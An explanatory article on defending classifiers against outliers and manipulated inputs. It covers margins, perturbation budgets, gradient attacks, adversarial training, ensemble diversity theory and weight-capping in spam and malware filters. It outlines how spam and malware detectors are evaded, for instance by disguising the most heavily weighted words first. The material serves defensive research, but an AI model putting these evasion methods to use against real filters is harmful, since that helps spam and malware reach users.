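# Feature diversity and model ensembles as defences against outliers and manipulated inputs

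## Classifiers, decision boundaries, outliers and manipulated inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, software into harmful and harmless, or photographs into cats, trucks and ships. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples and work well on new inputs that resemble those examples. Outliers are inputs that are unusual by accident, and the labels they get are close to arbitrary. Manipulated inputs are ones that someone has altered on purpose until the classifier gives the wrong answer. Engineers have long addressed both problems by basing the decision on many different measurements of the input, or by training several different models and combining their outputs in an ensemble. A manipulation that defeats one measurement or model should then leave the others working.

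*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on deliberately deceiving learned classifiers back to 2004, when several researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a simple filter and still leave it readable. Spammers used similar methods in practice, misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside attached pictures, and once filters could extract that text, spammers covered the pictures with random noise. The subject grew much larger from 2014, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep neural networks mislabel photographs. Specialists in image recognition call such a photograph an adversarial example. The term "manipulated input" covers both the photograph and the spam email.

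### Features, scores and margins

A classifier works on features, numbers that each record one measured property of the input. Take a spam filter with only two. The first, x₁, counts words typical of spam ("bad" words), and the second, x₂, counts words typical of ordinary mail ("good" words). Suppose that training has produced this score:

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3

A score of zero or more means spam. An email with four bad words and one good word scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the filter blocks it. On a chart with x₁ along one axis and x₂ along the other, the points with a score of zero form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, with spam on one side and legitimate mail on the other. The margin is the distance between an email's score and the value at which the label changes, so this email has a margin of 4. An email with two bad words and one good word scores 0. It still counts as spam,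 but it has no margin, and one more good word would let it through.

Neural networks have the same parts, but their boundaries curve. The features of an image are usually the brightness values of its pixels. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 features. A network with ten classes computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest of the other nine, and an attacker tries to close it. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that attacks succeed more often when they measure this gap in probabilities instead of raw scores.

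### Outliers, unusual inputs and manipulated inputs

An outlier in the training data distorts the filter before any new mail arrives. Suppose the training set includes one legitimate email with fifty bad words, perhaps a pharmacist's stock list. Misclassifying this email adds a large error, so a training method that minimises total error lowers the weight on bad words. The boundary shifts towards the odd email, and ordinary spam starts to get through. Attackers can plant such examples deliberately, which is called poisoning. In evasion, the other main kind of attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes only the inputs to the finished classifier.

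An unusual input at prediction time does not move the boundary, but it lies far from every training example. An email in a language that the word lists do not cover scores 0 − 0 − 3 = −3 and passes as legitimate only because of the constant in the formula. A long document with 60 bad words and 100 good ones scores 17, far above the obvious spam in the first example, although the training data contained nothing like it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) explains that training adjusts the score where examples exist and that almost nothing constrains it elsewhere, so a high score far from the training data is poor evidence of the input's class.

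An attacker constructs a manipulated input deliberately, looking for the worst case. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. For an input x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a manipulated input is any valid input z that gets a label other than c and satisfies d(x, z) ≤ ε. Here d is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change x.

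A worst-case change to an input can move a classifier's score much further than a random change of the same size. In a linear score over 1,000 features, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shifting every feature by one unit in a random direction typically moves the score by about √1000, or 32, because most of the shifts cancel. If an attacker picks the directions so that every shift pushes the score the same way, it moves by 1,000. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise of a given size and still fail against a chosen change that is no larger in any single feature.

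### Distances and budgets

Four distances are commonly used to measure the size of an edit, and which of two edits is smaller can depend on the distance chosen. In the earlier example of an email with four bad words and one good word, a spammer could get past the filter by disguising two bad words and adding a good one, which brings the score to −1, or by disguising three bad words, which brings it to −2. The l0 distance counts how many features changed, so it is 2 for the first edit and 1 for the second. The l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes and is 3 for both. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, about 2.24 for the first and 3 for the second. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, 2 for the first and 3 for the second.

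| Distance | In an email | In an image | Usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many different words the attacker inserts or disguises | how many pixels change, by any amount | 20 pixels; 20 to 100 pixels |
| l1 | total number of words added and removed | total brightness shifted | 12; 40 |
| l2 | straight-line distance between word counts | overall size of the change, with large shifts weighing more | 0.5; 3.0 |
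| l-infinity | the largest change in any one word's count | the largest shift in any one colour value | 8/255; 4/255 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which researchers usually test at 224 × 224 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) is the source of the pixel counts, which it applies to networks already trained to resist attack. The other budgets come from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) and apply to colour values from 0 to 1. Screens divide that range into 255 steps, so 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight steps. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, allows about two steps each, and an l1 budget of 12 allows about one. The attacker can also concentrate the whole l1 or l2 budget on a few pixels, which makes the change easy to see.

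The l0 and l1 distances suit emails because a spammer's effort depends on how many words they change. An l-infinity limit of one would let the spammer add or drop one copy of every word in the vocabulary, which amounts to writing a different message. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) considers filters that record only whether each word is present, and limits how many words the attacker can change. The best attack on a linear filter then goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, inserting each missing word that lowers the score and disguising each present word that raises it, until it reaches the limit. Other fields have further constraints. In PDF malware, for example, an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove it.

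A budget is an imperfect proxy for whether a person would still give an altered input its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack had altered within the 8/255 limit. They estimate that about a tenth of such pictures no longer fit their original label, so people too would score only about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect result at this budget would be the wrong target. Scionis and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of budgets and found that the ranking of defences changes with the budget. Under l2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. A model that resists small changes spread over a whole image may also still be vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

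### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's structure and every trained parameter, and can compute on a private copy exactly how the score responds to any change in the input. Few real spammers have this access, but designers still test against white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen, and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

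An attacker with less access can build a substitute for the target model. Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker collects emails similar to those the filter learned from, records the filter's answers to them, and trains a separate model on those answers. The attacker, who knows everything about the substitute, makes manipulated inputs for it and sends them to the real filter. These inputs often work there too, an effect called transfer.

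An attacker may also query the target directly instead of using a substitute. Some services return a probability with each label, which shows whether a change is helping. Others return only the label, so a label-query attack must locate the decision boundary by repeatedly altering the input and checking whether the label changes. Biggio and Roli qualify the claim that such attacks need no substantial knowledge of the system. The attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and which features matter. For images, the features are known because they are the pixels.

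The term "decision-boundary attack" can mean any evasion attack, since they all move an input across the boundary, or more narrowly a label-query attack. The name of Fast Adaptive Boundary, a well-known white-box method, adds to the confusion.

### Gradient attacks, the standard test and adversarial training

With white-box access the usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of a model's error with respect to the input is a list with one number per feature, which tells how fast the error grows as that feature increases. PGD moves every feature a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that has gone over the budget, and repeats. For an l-infinity budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

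xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is the error, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the trimming. For the two-word spam filter the gradient of the score is the pair of weights, (2, −1), at every point, and an attack on the score follows it downhill: fewer bad words, more good ones. In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, which is why the attack needs many small steps.

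PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual error measure rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress, which is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with an error measure that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third is Fast Adaptive Boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model repeatedly, up to 5,000 times per input. A model passes on an input only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published defences. In all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

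Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after an attack within a stated budget. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack may find manipulated inputs that this one missed. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof covering every change within the budget, can rule this out. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 network called MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack later adapted to it, both at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. An ordinary network in the same table correctly labels 94.78% of unmodified images and 0.0% of attacked ones.

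Adversarial training is the most dependable way to raise accuracy under attack from zero. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and trains it to label the attacked inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a nested problem of finding the parameters that minimise the largest error an attacker can cause within the budget. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. The top model on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unmodified images, after training on 300 million synthetic images.

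Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks, matched as closely as possible in design, and found that the adversarially trained ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on normal inputs.

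### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models, called its members, into one decision, usually by averaging or majority voting. Suppose three spam filters give an email probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 of being spam, and the threshold is 0.5. The average is about 0.57, so the email is classified as spam. A majority vote classifies it as legitimate, two to one. Averaging takes account of each member's confidence, which helps when that confidence is justified and hurts when a single member is badly wrong. Majority voting counts every member equally. Under either rule, combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

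An ensemble can combine models with different strengths. MixedNUTS, an ensemble listed on RobustBench, joins a network with high ordinary accuracy to an adversarially trained one. It correctly classifies 95.19% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, more than the ordinary network in the table, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, four percentage points below the leader's.

An attacker with white-box access can treat an ensemble as one larger classifier with its own boundary and margins. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, the gradient of the average is the average of the members' gradients, so PGD runs on it unchanged. If the members vote, the vote count changes in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient, but the attacker can run PGD on the average of the members' scores and check at each step whether the vote has flipped.

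## Why combining different models reduces error, and what an attacker changes

Averaging several models' predictions of the same quantity cancels errors in opposite directions. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived an exact formula for the resulting reduction in squared error. They were writing about neural networks, but the formula holds for any kind of model.

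### The ambiguity decomposition

Take one input with correct value y. Let fᵢ be the prediction of member i, f̄ the average prediction of the M members, and eᵢ = fᵢ − y the error of member i. The average of these errors, ē, is the ensemble's own error, f̄ − y. The gap between member i and the ensemble, fᵢ − f̄, therefore equals eᵢ − ē. Squaring the gap and averaging over the members gives

mean (fᵢ − f̄)² = mean (eᵢ² − 2eᵢē + ē²) = mean eᵢ² − ē²

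and rearranging gives the decomposition:

(f̄ − y)² = mean (fᵢ − y)² − mean (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared difference between their predictions and the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby called the subtracted term the ambiguity, and it measures how much the members disagree. Because the ambiguity cannot be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never larger than its members' average.

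The three spam filters of the previous section gave an email probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. If the email is spam (y = 1), their squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.36, or 0.243 on average. The disagreement is 0.056. The ensemble's prediction of 0.567 has a squared error of 0.188, which equals the average error minus the disagreement, up to rounding. The guarantee is only relative to the average member. The filter that gave 0.9 did far better alone, with an error of 0.01, so there would be no reason to average if we knew in advance which filter to trust.

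The disagreement would still be 0.056 if the email were legitimate, because its formula does not include the label y. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to estimate disagreement from unlabelled examples, which are usually easy to get. They also pointed out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

Making ensemble members disagree more tends to make each one less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 random examples. They withheld a different set of examples from each network so that the networks would differ, but this also left each network with less to learn from. Withholding 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups the error went up or down.

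### Correlated errors put a floor under the gain

A second formula shows how the gain depends on the number of members. A model's prediction on a fixed input is partly a matter of chance, since it depends on which examples happened to be in the training set and on the random starting weights. Suppose that each of M members has a prediction with variance s², and that any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M²:

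(1/M²) · [M·s² + M(M − 1)·ρs²] = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

With ten members, s² = 1 and no correlation, the variance falls to 0.10. With a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64. With a hundred members, the variance is 0.01 without correlation and 0.604 with it. The shared part, ρs², remains however many members there are. Models trained on the same examples with the same features usually share much of their error, so the first few members tend to bring most of the benefit.

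Averaging also leaves untouched any error that all members make in the same direction. If ten filters all underrate spam in a language missing from their training data, so will their average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) put the pieces together in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. Apart from noise that no model can remove, they proved that

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

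Bias is the error of a model's typical prediction, variance is how much the prediction changes between training runs, and diversity is the expected value of Krogh and Vedelsby's disagreement term. The result holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, provided that the members are combined in a way that matches the loss. For cross-entropy, this means taking a normalised geometric mean of the members' probabilities, not the plain average.

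Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should not simply maximise diversity, since it reduces loss only when bias and variance stay fixed. They compared ensembles of small networks, with 20 hidden units each, and larger ones, with 100, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The small networks were much more diverse, but the larger ones made a better ensemble because each was more accurate. When they added more decision trees of a fixed depth to an ensemble, average bias and variance stayed constant and the whole improvement came from diversity. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also notes that, in practice, steps that raise diversity often change bias and variance too, so the loss can rise or fall.

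Majority voting, unlike averaging, does not guarantee that the ensemble will do at least as well as its average member. The three filters voted two to one that the email was legitimate. If it is legitimate, a third of the members are wrong and the ensemble is right. If it is spam, two thirds of the members are wrong and so is the ensemble, which makes it worse than its average member. The votes are the same in both cases, so the ensemble's gain over its average member depends on the true label. Wood and colleagues proved that no rule for combining the members can avoid this dependence when the loss counts mistakes.

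### What changes when someone chooses the input

Voting can greatly reduce error when an ensemble's members fail independently. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies collections of models that fit the same data about equally well but rely on different logic. It proves that if an altered input fools the members independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially with the number of members. For example, if the input fools each member with probability 0.3, it fools a majority with probability 0.216 in an ensemble of three, 0.078 in an ensemble of eleven and 0.026 in an ensemble of twenty-one.

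It is plausible that an ensemble's members err independently on an input designed to fool some other model, but this is a poor assumption when the attacker has the ensemble and searches for an input on which its members fail together. The ambiguity decomposition still holds at the input the attacker finds, since it is an algebraic identity. But disagreement measured on ordinary mail is not evidence that the members will disagree on that input.

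One guarantee still holds under attack when the ensemble averages its members' scores and the loss is squared error. Whatever change the attacker makes, the ensemble's loss is at most its members' average loss on the same changed input, and no member's loss there can exceed its own worst case. The ensemble's worst-case loss is therefore at most the average of its members' worst-case losses, but it can be much higher than that of the most robust member. If two members have worst-case losses of 1 and 9, the guarantee is only that the pair's worst-case loss is at most 5.

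The usual diversity statistics also stop being meaningful under attack. Most of them compare members' errors on the same inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which covers defences against prompts designed to make a language model break its rules, points out that an attacker who optimises separately against each member produces a different input for each. There is then no common input on which to compare errors. The paper also repeats an older finding from research on combined classifiers, that an attacker who exploits a weakness shared by all members can defeat the whole system with the effort needed to defeat one.

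### A linear example, budget by budget

How much combining models helps against a deliberate attack depends heavily on how the limit on the attacker's change to the input is measured. The reason can be seen in a linear model, whose score is w · x + b, where w is the vector of weights. A change δ to the input moves the score by w · δ, so if the input has margin m, the attacker needs a change with |w · δ| = m.

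Under each distance, the most that a change of size ε can move the score is ε times a norm of the weights, meaning a measure of their overall size. Mathematicians call it the dual norm of the distance:

- For l1, it is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to spend the whole budget on that one feature.
- For l2, it is the ordinary length of w, because the best change is proportional to the weights.
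- For l-infinity, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can shift every feature by ε at once.

The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore m divided by the dual norm.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, each using its own block of four features, with every weight equal to 1 and a margin of 2 at the input in question. Each member has a largest weight of 1, a weight length of 2 and a weight sum of 4. Averaging the four gives a model with sixteen features, each with weight 1/4, and the margin is still 2. The largest weight falls to 1/4 and the weight length falls to √(16 × 1/16) = 1, but the weight sum is still 4.

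| Budget | Change needed against one member | Change needed against the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 / 1 = 2 | 2 / (1/4) = 8 | 4 |
| l2 | 2 / 2 = 1 | 2 / 1 = 2 | 2 |
| l-infinity | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 1 |

With M members the ratios are M under l1, √M under l2 and 1 under l-infinity. Since the blocks do not overlap, the attacker can beat the average by making the same attack on every block. The l1 sizes of the four attacks add up, as do the squares of their l2 sizes. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single feature, so it is the same whether the attacker shifts sixteen features by 0.5 or only four.

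Giving the members separate vocabularies therefore hinders a spammer who is limited in how many words they can change, but in this model, giving them separate pixels doesn't hinder an attacker who can shift every pixel by up to 8/255. The combination rule also matters. If the four members voted and the attacker had to flip three of them, an l1 change of about 6 would be enough, compared with 8 if their outputs were averaged.

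The ensemble in this example is harder to evade because its weights are more even, and a designer could give a single model even weights directly. The average of linear models is itself a linear model, so a single filter with sixteen weights of 1/4 would be exactly as hard to evade.

Members with overlapping features gain less. Suppose that all M members have weight vectors of length W, and that the average cosine of the angle between two of them is c. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Then the squared length of the average weight vector is

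W² · [c + (1 − c)/M]

which has the same form as the variance formula, with c in place of ρ. Ten members at right angles to one another force an l2 attacker to make a change √10, or about 3.2, times as large as against one member. With c = 0.6 the factor is only 1.25. Negative cosines shrink the average vector further, but this has a limit. When c reaches −1/(M − 1), the weights cancel completely, and the averaged linear model gives every input the same score. No attack can move such a classifier, and it cannot classify anything either.

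### Diversity under attack

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* whether the ambiguity decomposition has a counterpart for attacked ensembles. They define diversity under attack as the average of the members' worst-case squared losses minus the ensemble's worst-case squared loss, with each worst case taken over all changes within the budget. This is easy to compute in the linear case. For neural networks, they proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even with two networks built from ReLU units. These units, the most common kind, output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. NP-hard means that a fast method that always worked would also give fast solutions to many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

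Guo and colleagues' proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in a network g. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of clauses, each an "or" of up to three terms. Each input feature of g represents one variable, with a positive change for true and a negative one for false. ReLU units can compute maxima, which replace "or", and minima, which replace "and". The output of g reaches its highest possible value within the budget only if the puzzle has a solution.

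They then add one more input feature, t, and make two members, essentially min(g, t) and min(g, −t). The average of the two never rises above zero, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is always the same known number. But each member alone can reach the highest value when the puzzle has a solution, so computing the pair's diversity exactly would reveal whether a solution exists. This result applies to exact answers in the worst case, and approximations can still be useful for particular networks.

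Guo and colleagues' own approximation treats each network as linear near the input. Let rⱼ be the size of member j's error on the unaltered input and gⱼ the dual norm of its gradient, the network's counterpart of the weights in a linear model. The attacker can enlarge the error by at most ε·gⱼ, so the member's worst-case loss is (rⱼ + ε·gⱼ)². Writing R and G for the same quantities in the ensemble, the difference between the average member and the ensemble comes out as

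(mean rⱼ² − R²) + ε² · (mean gⱼ² − G²) + 2ε · (mean rⱼgⱼ − R·G)

These three terms are prediction diversity, gradient diversity and cross diversity. Prediction diversity equals Krogh and Vedelsby's disagreement and does not depend on the budget. Gradient diversity grows with the square of the budget, so it matters mainly for large changes. Cross diversity depends on how the members' errors and gradients combine.

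For the four linear members above, the formula gives a gradient diversity of (15/16)ε² under l1, 3ε² under l2 and zero under l-infinity. Under l-infinity, members whose gradients have equal dual norms add gradient diversity only if their gradients partly cancel in the average. This requires opposite signs on some of the same features, so using different features is not enough.

Several earlier training methods aimed for a small or negative average cosine between the members' gradients. Guo and colleagues use a small example to show that this cosine alone is not enough to judge an ensemble. The input is (1, 0), its correct value is 1, and the attacker has an l2 budget of 2. Ensemble A consists of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂. Ensemble B consists of 1.23x₁ + 1.99x₂ and 1.23x₁ − 1.99x₂, with rounded coefficients. In both ensembles, the gradients meet at an angle of about 117 degrees and the members'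 average worst-case loss is 24.

Ensemble A averages to x₁ − x₂, which predicts the correct value before the attack and has a gradient of length √2, so its worst-case loss is (2√2)² = 8. Ensemble B averages to 1.23x₁. Its prediction is off by 0.23 before the attack, but its gradient is shorter, and its worst-case loss is about 7.2. The two ensembles have almost the same gradient diversity, 16 for A and 15.8 for B. B does better because it also has a cross diversity of about 1. A has no cross diversity because both its members predict the correct value before the attack.

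Guo and colleagues found the same gap in small image networks. When they increased the number of networks in an ensemble from two to twelve, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling while the average cosine stayed almost constant. They then designed a training method that raises gradient and cross diversity together.

The linear approximation is limited as a guide to defence because it uses the gradient only at the unaltered input, and a network's gradient can change a lot within the attacker's budget. The formula treats a short gradient as protection, but gradient masking also produces short gradients, even when manipulated inputs that fool the network are close by. Guo and colleagues considered a second-order version, which would account for some of this change, but found no general closed formula for the worst-case loss.

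### An error theory for pairs of networks

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) sought a guarantee on the number of mistakes rather than the squared error. Their theory concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two examples from different classes that lie very close together. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so a network that confidently and correctly labels one example in a pair will tend to mislabel the other as the same class.

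Two such networks can do better than one if they succeed on different examples. In Deng and Mu's illustration, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the first example and 0.36 on the second, while the other gives it 0.37 and 0.89. Each network gets one example wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives the correct class 0.635 and 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right. This works because each network is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong.

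They prove that two networks, combined by averaging or by taking the higher probability for each class, make fewer mistakes on ambiguous pairs than one network does, on average over possible networks. The theorem assumes that the networks are multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers), with curvature and weights limited so that their predictions don't change quickly between neighbouring points. Each network must also be correct on an example from a pair with probability p of at least 42.5%, with a score above one half by a fixed amount, and the score it gives its wrong label for the neighbour must be no higher. The scores for the remaining classes must be small.

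Under these conditions, the expected error rate on a pair is 1 − p + p²/2 for one network and at most 1 − 3p² + 3p³ − (3/4)p⁴ for the ensemble. At p = 0.5, these are 62.5% and 57.8%. The ensemble's bound is below the single network's error rate only when p exceeds about 0.425, which is the reason for the requirement.

The proof multiplies the two networks' probabilities of success, which is valid only if their successes are independent. Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to meet that condition, especially when an attacker looks for their shared failures. The theorem's error rate applies to pairs that are already hard to tell apart and involves no search over altered inputs, so it does not bound the damage from an attack on the finished ensemble. Deng and Mu also list the restriction to two multilayer perceptrons as a limitation.

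Deng and Mu also tested how well real networks fit the assumptions by attacking six ensembles on CIFAR-10 and counting how often individual members still labelled the altered images correctly. The share ranged from 41.9% to 51.0%, and one ensemble fell below the 42.5% threshold. However, in the three ensembles for which they reported confidence scores, 20%, 44% and 50% of the correct answers had a probability below one half, which the theorem does not allow. Counting only the correct answers above one half, the members of these ensembles succeeded on about 38%, 26% and 26% of the images, all below the threshold.

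## Spreading a decision over many features

A spammer must alter more words to get past a linear filter if its weights are more even. A designer can even out the weights by averaging several filters or by training one filter with that aim.

### Hardness of evasion and weight evenness

Hardness of evasion is the smallest change that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over a set of such inputs. For a spam filter whose features each record only whether a word is present, it is the average minimum number of words that a spammer must remove, disguise or add. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009) used this measure in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* to study whether ensembles make a spam filter harder to evade.

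Weight evenness needs only the filter's weights. Sort their absolute values from largest to smallest, and let F(k) be the share of the total that the k largest hold. For a filter with d features, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, write evenness as

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − F(1) − F(2) − … − F(d)]

E is 0 when one feature has all the weight and 1 when all the weights are the same size.

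For example, a spam filter looks for five suspicious words, each with a weight. It adds up the weights of the words an email contains and blocks the email if the total is 2.5 or more. One spam email contains all five words.

Suppose first that the weights are 4, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The spam scores 5, and removing the first word lowers its score to 1, so one change is enough. The shares F(1) to F(5) are 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. They add up to 4.5, so E = (2/4) · (5 − 4.5) = 0.25.

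If each word has a weight of 1 instead, the spam still scores 5, but the spammer has to remove three words to get below 2.5. The shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which add up to 3, so E = (2/4) · (5 − 3) = 1.

Evenness is much quicker to compute than hardness of evasion, which requires an attack on every malicious input. But evenness doesn't depend on the threshold or on the words that spam actually contains. With a threshold of 4.5, the second filter would miss the email after one word was removed, even though its evenness would still be 1.

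### Averaging filters to even out the weights

Training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and spammers can guess many of those words. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed limiting these weights and relying more on weaker words, even if this made the filter somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail. One of their methods, averaging, trains several linear filters on the same emails, each with a random subset of the words, and averages their weights to produce the final filter. A filter trained without the strongest word has to rely on weaker ones, which would otherwise have received less weight.

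The designer draws these subsets once, before training. Some later defences draw a new subset for every query, and others take a vote among separate blocks of features to give a provable guarantee.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, pointed out that averaging is nearly the same as the random subspace method, a standard way to build ensembles. They tested that method alongside bagging, which gives each member all the features but a random resample of the training examples. They used TREC 2007, a public collection of 75,419 real emails, about two thirds of them spam. They trained on 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000.

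They built two kinds of filter. One was a text filter that recorded which of 20,000 words appeared in a message. The other used 549 yes/no tests from SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that adds up weighted clues such as malformed headers. They set the weights with logistic regression and with a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates the classes by the widest gap. The table shows some of the SVM results. Accuracy, measured with no attack, is the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 10%, as a percentage of the maximum.

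| Source of the weights | Text filter: evenness | Text filter: accuracy | SpamAssassin: evenness | SpamAssassin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SVM | 0.233 | 99.3% | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| 20 SVMs, each on a 30% resample of the emails | 0.274 | 99.7% | 0.143 | 98.4% |
| 20 SVMs, each on 30% of the features | 0.251 | 99.2% | 0.434 | 96.8% |
| SpamAssassin developers' own weights | – | – | 0.601 | 97.4% |

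Biggio and colleagues then attacked the filters by changing the most heavily weighted features first. For the text filters, bagging always improved robustness. Random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly once the ensemble had ten or more members, but they never helped the SVM, even when they made its weights more uniform.

With SpamAssassin, by contrast, bagging changed little, while random feature subsets nearly always helped. Under heavy attack, they matched or beat the weights that its developers had tuned by hand. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the nine SpamAssassin tests that report the result of its built-in text classifier. These nine are far more informative than the rest, so a single SVM relies heavily on them. An ensemble member that receives few or none of them must use the other tests.

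The attacker's knowledge made a bigger difference than either method. An attacker who knew all the weights needed fewer than 20 word changes to cut the accuracy of the single logistic regression text filter from 99% to 80%. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the words needed more than 60, and one who picked words at random needed more than 400.

In these experiments, filters with more even weights were mostly more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers, each on its own 200 emails, and found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights were and how hard it was to evade. Both results can be right, because evenness measures only the relative sizes of a classifier's weights. Biggio and colleagues compared variants of one filter trained on the same emails, so thresholds and margins probably differed little between them. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers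 came from different small samples, so their thresholds and margins may have differed more. Evenness can help a designer choose between versions of the same filter, but it is a poor way to compare unrelated ones.

### Capping every weight

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) controlled the weights during training. They worked on Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular text string, such as a requested permission or a network address.

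Since changing one feature can never lower the score by more than the largest absolute weight, Demontis and colleagues put a limit on that weight. Their method, Sec-SVM, solves the usual SVM training problem with one added condition:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), with a lower and an upper limit on every weight

Here f is the score, yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and C sets how much training errors count. The sum penalises every training app that does not clear the boundary by at least 1. The cap on the weights is meaningful because this target is fixed. If a piece of malware has a margin of 1, changing one feature with weight 2.5 can carry it across the boundary, but no single change can do so if every weight is at most 0.5.

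Demontis and colleagues tested Sec-SVM on 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps. They trained on 30,000 of them, kept the 10,000 most informative strings, and averaged the results of ten runs. They compared Sec-SVM with Drebin's plain SVM and with the average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the apps and half of the features. All detection rates are at a 1% false-alarm rate. With no attack, the averaged SVMs detected the most malicious apps, over 96%, and the other two were slightly worse.

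The largest weight was about 2.5 for the plain SVM, 1 for the averaged SVMs and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. When the attacker knew all the weights, two feature changes cut the plain SVM's detection rate to 60%, and it took fifteen to cut Sec-SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though by their figures it is 7.5-fold.

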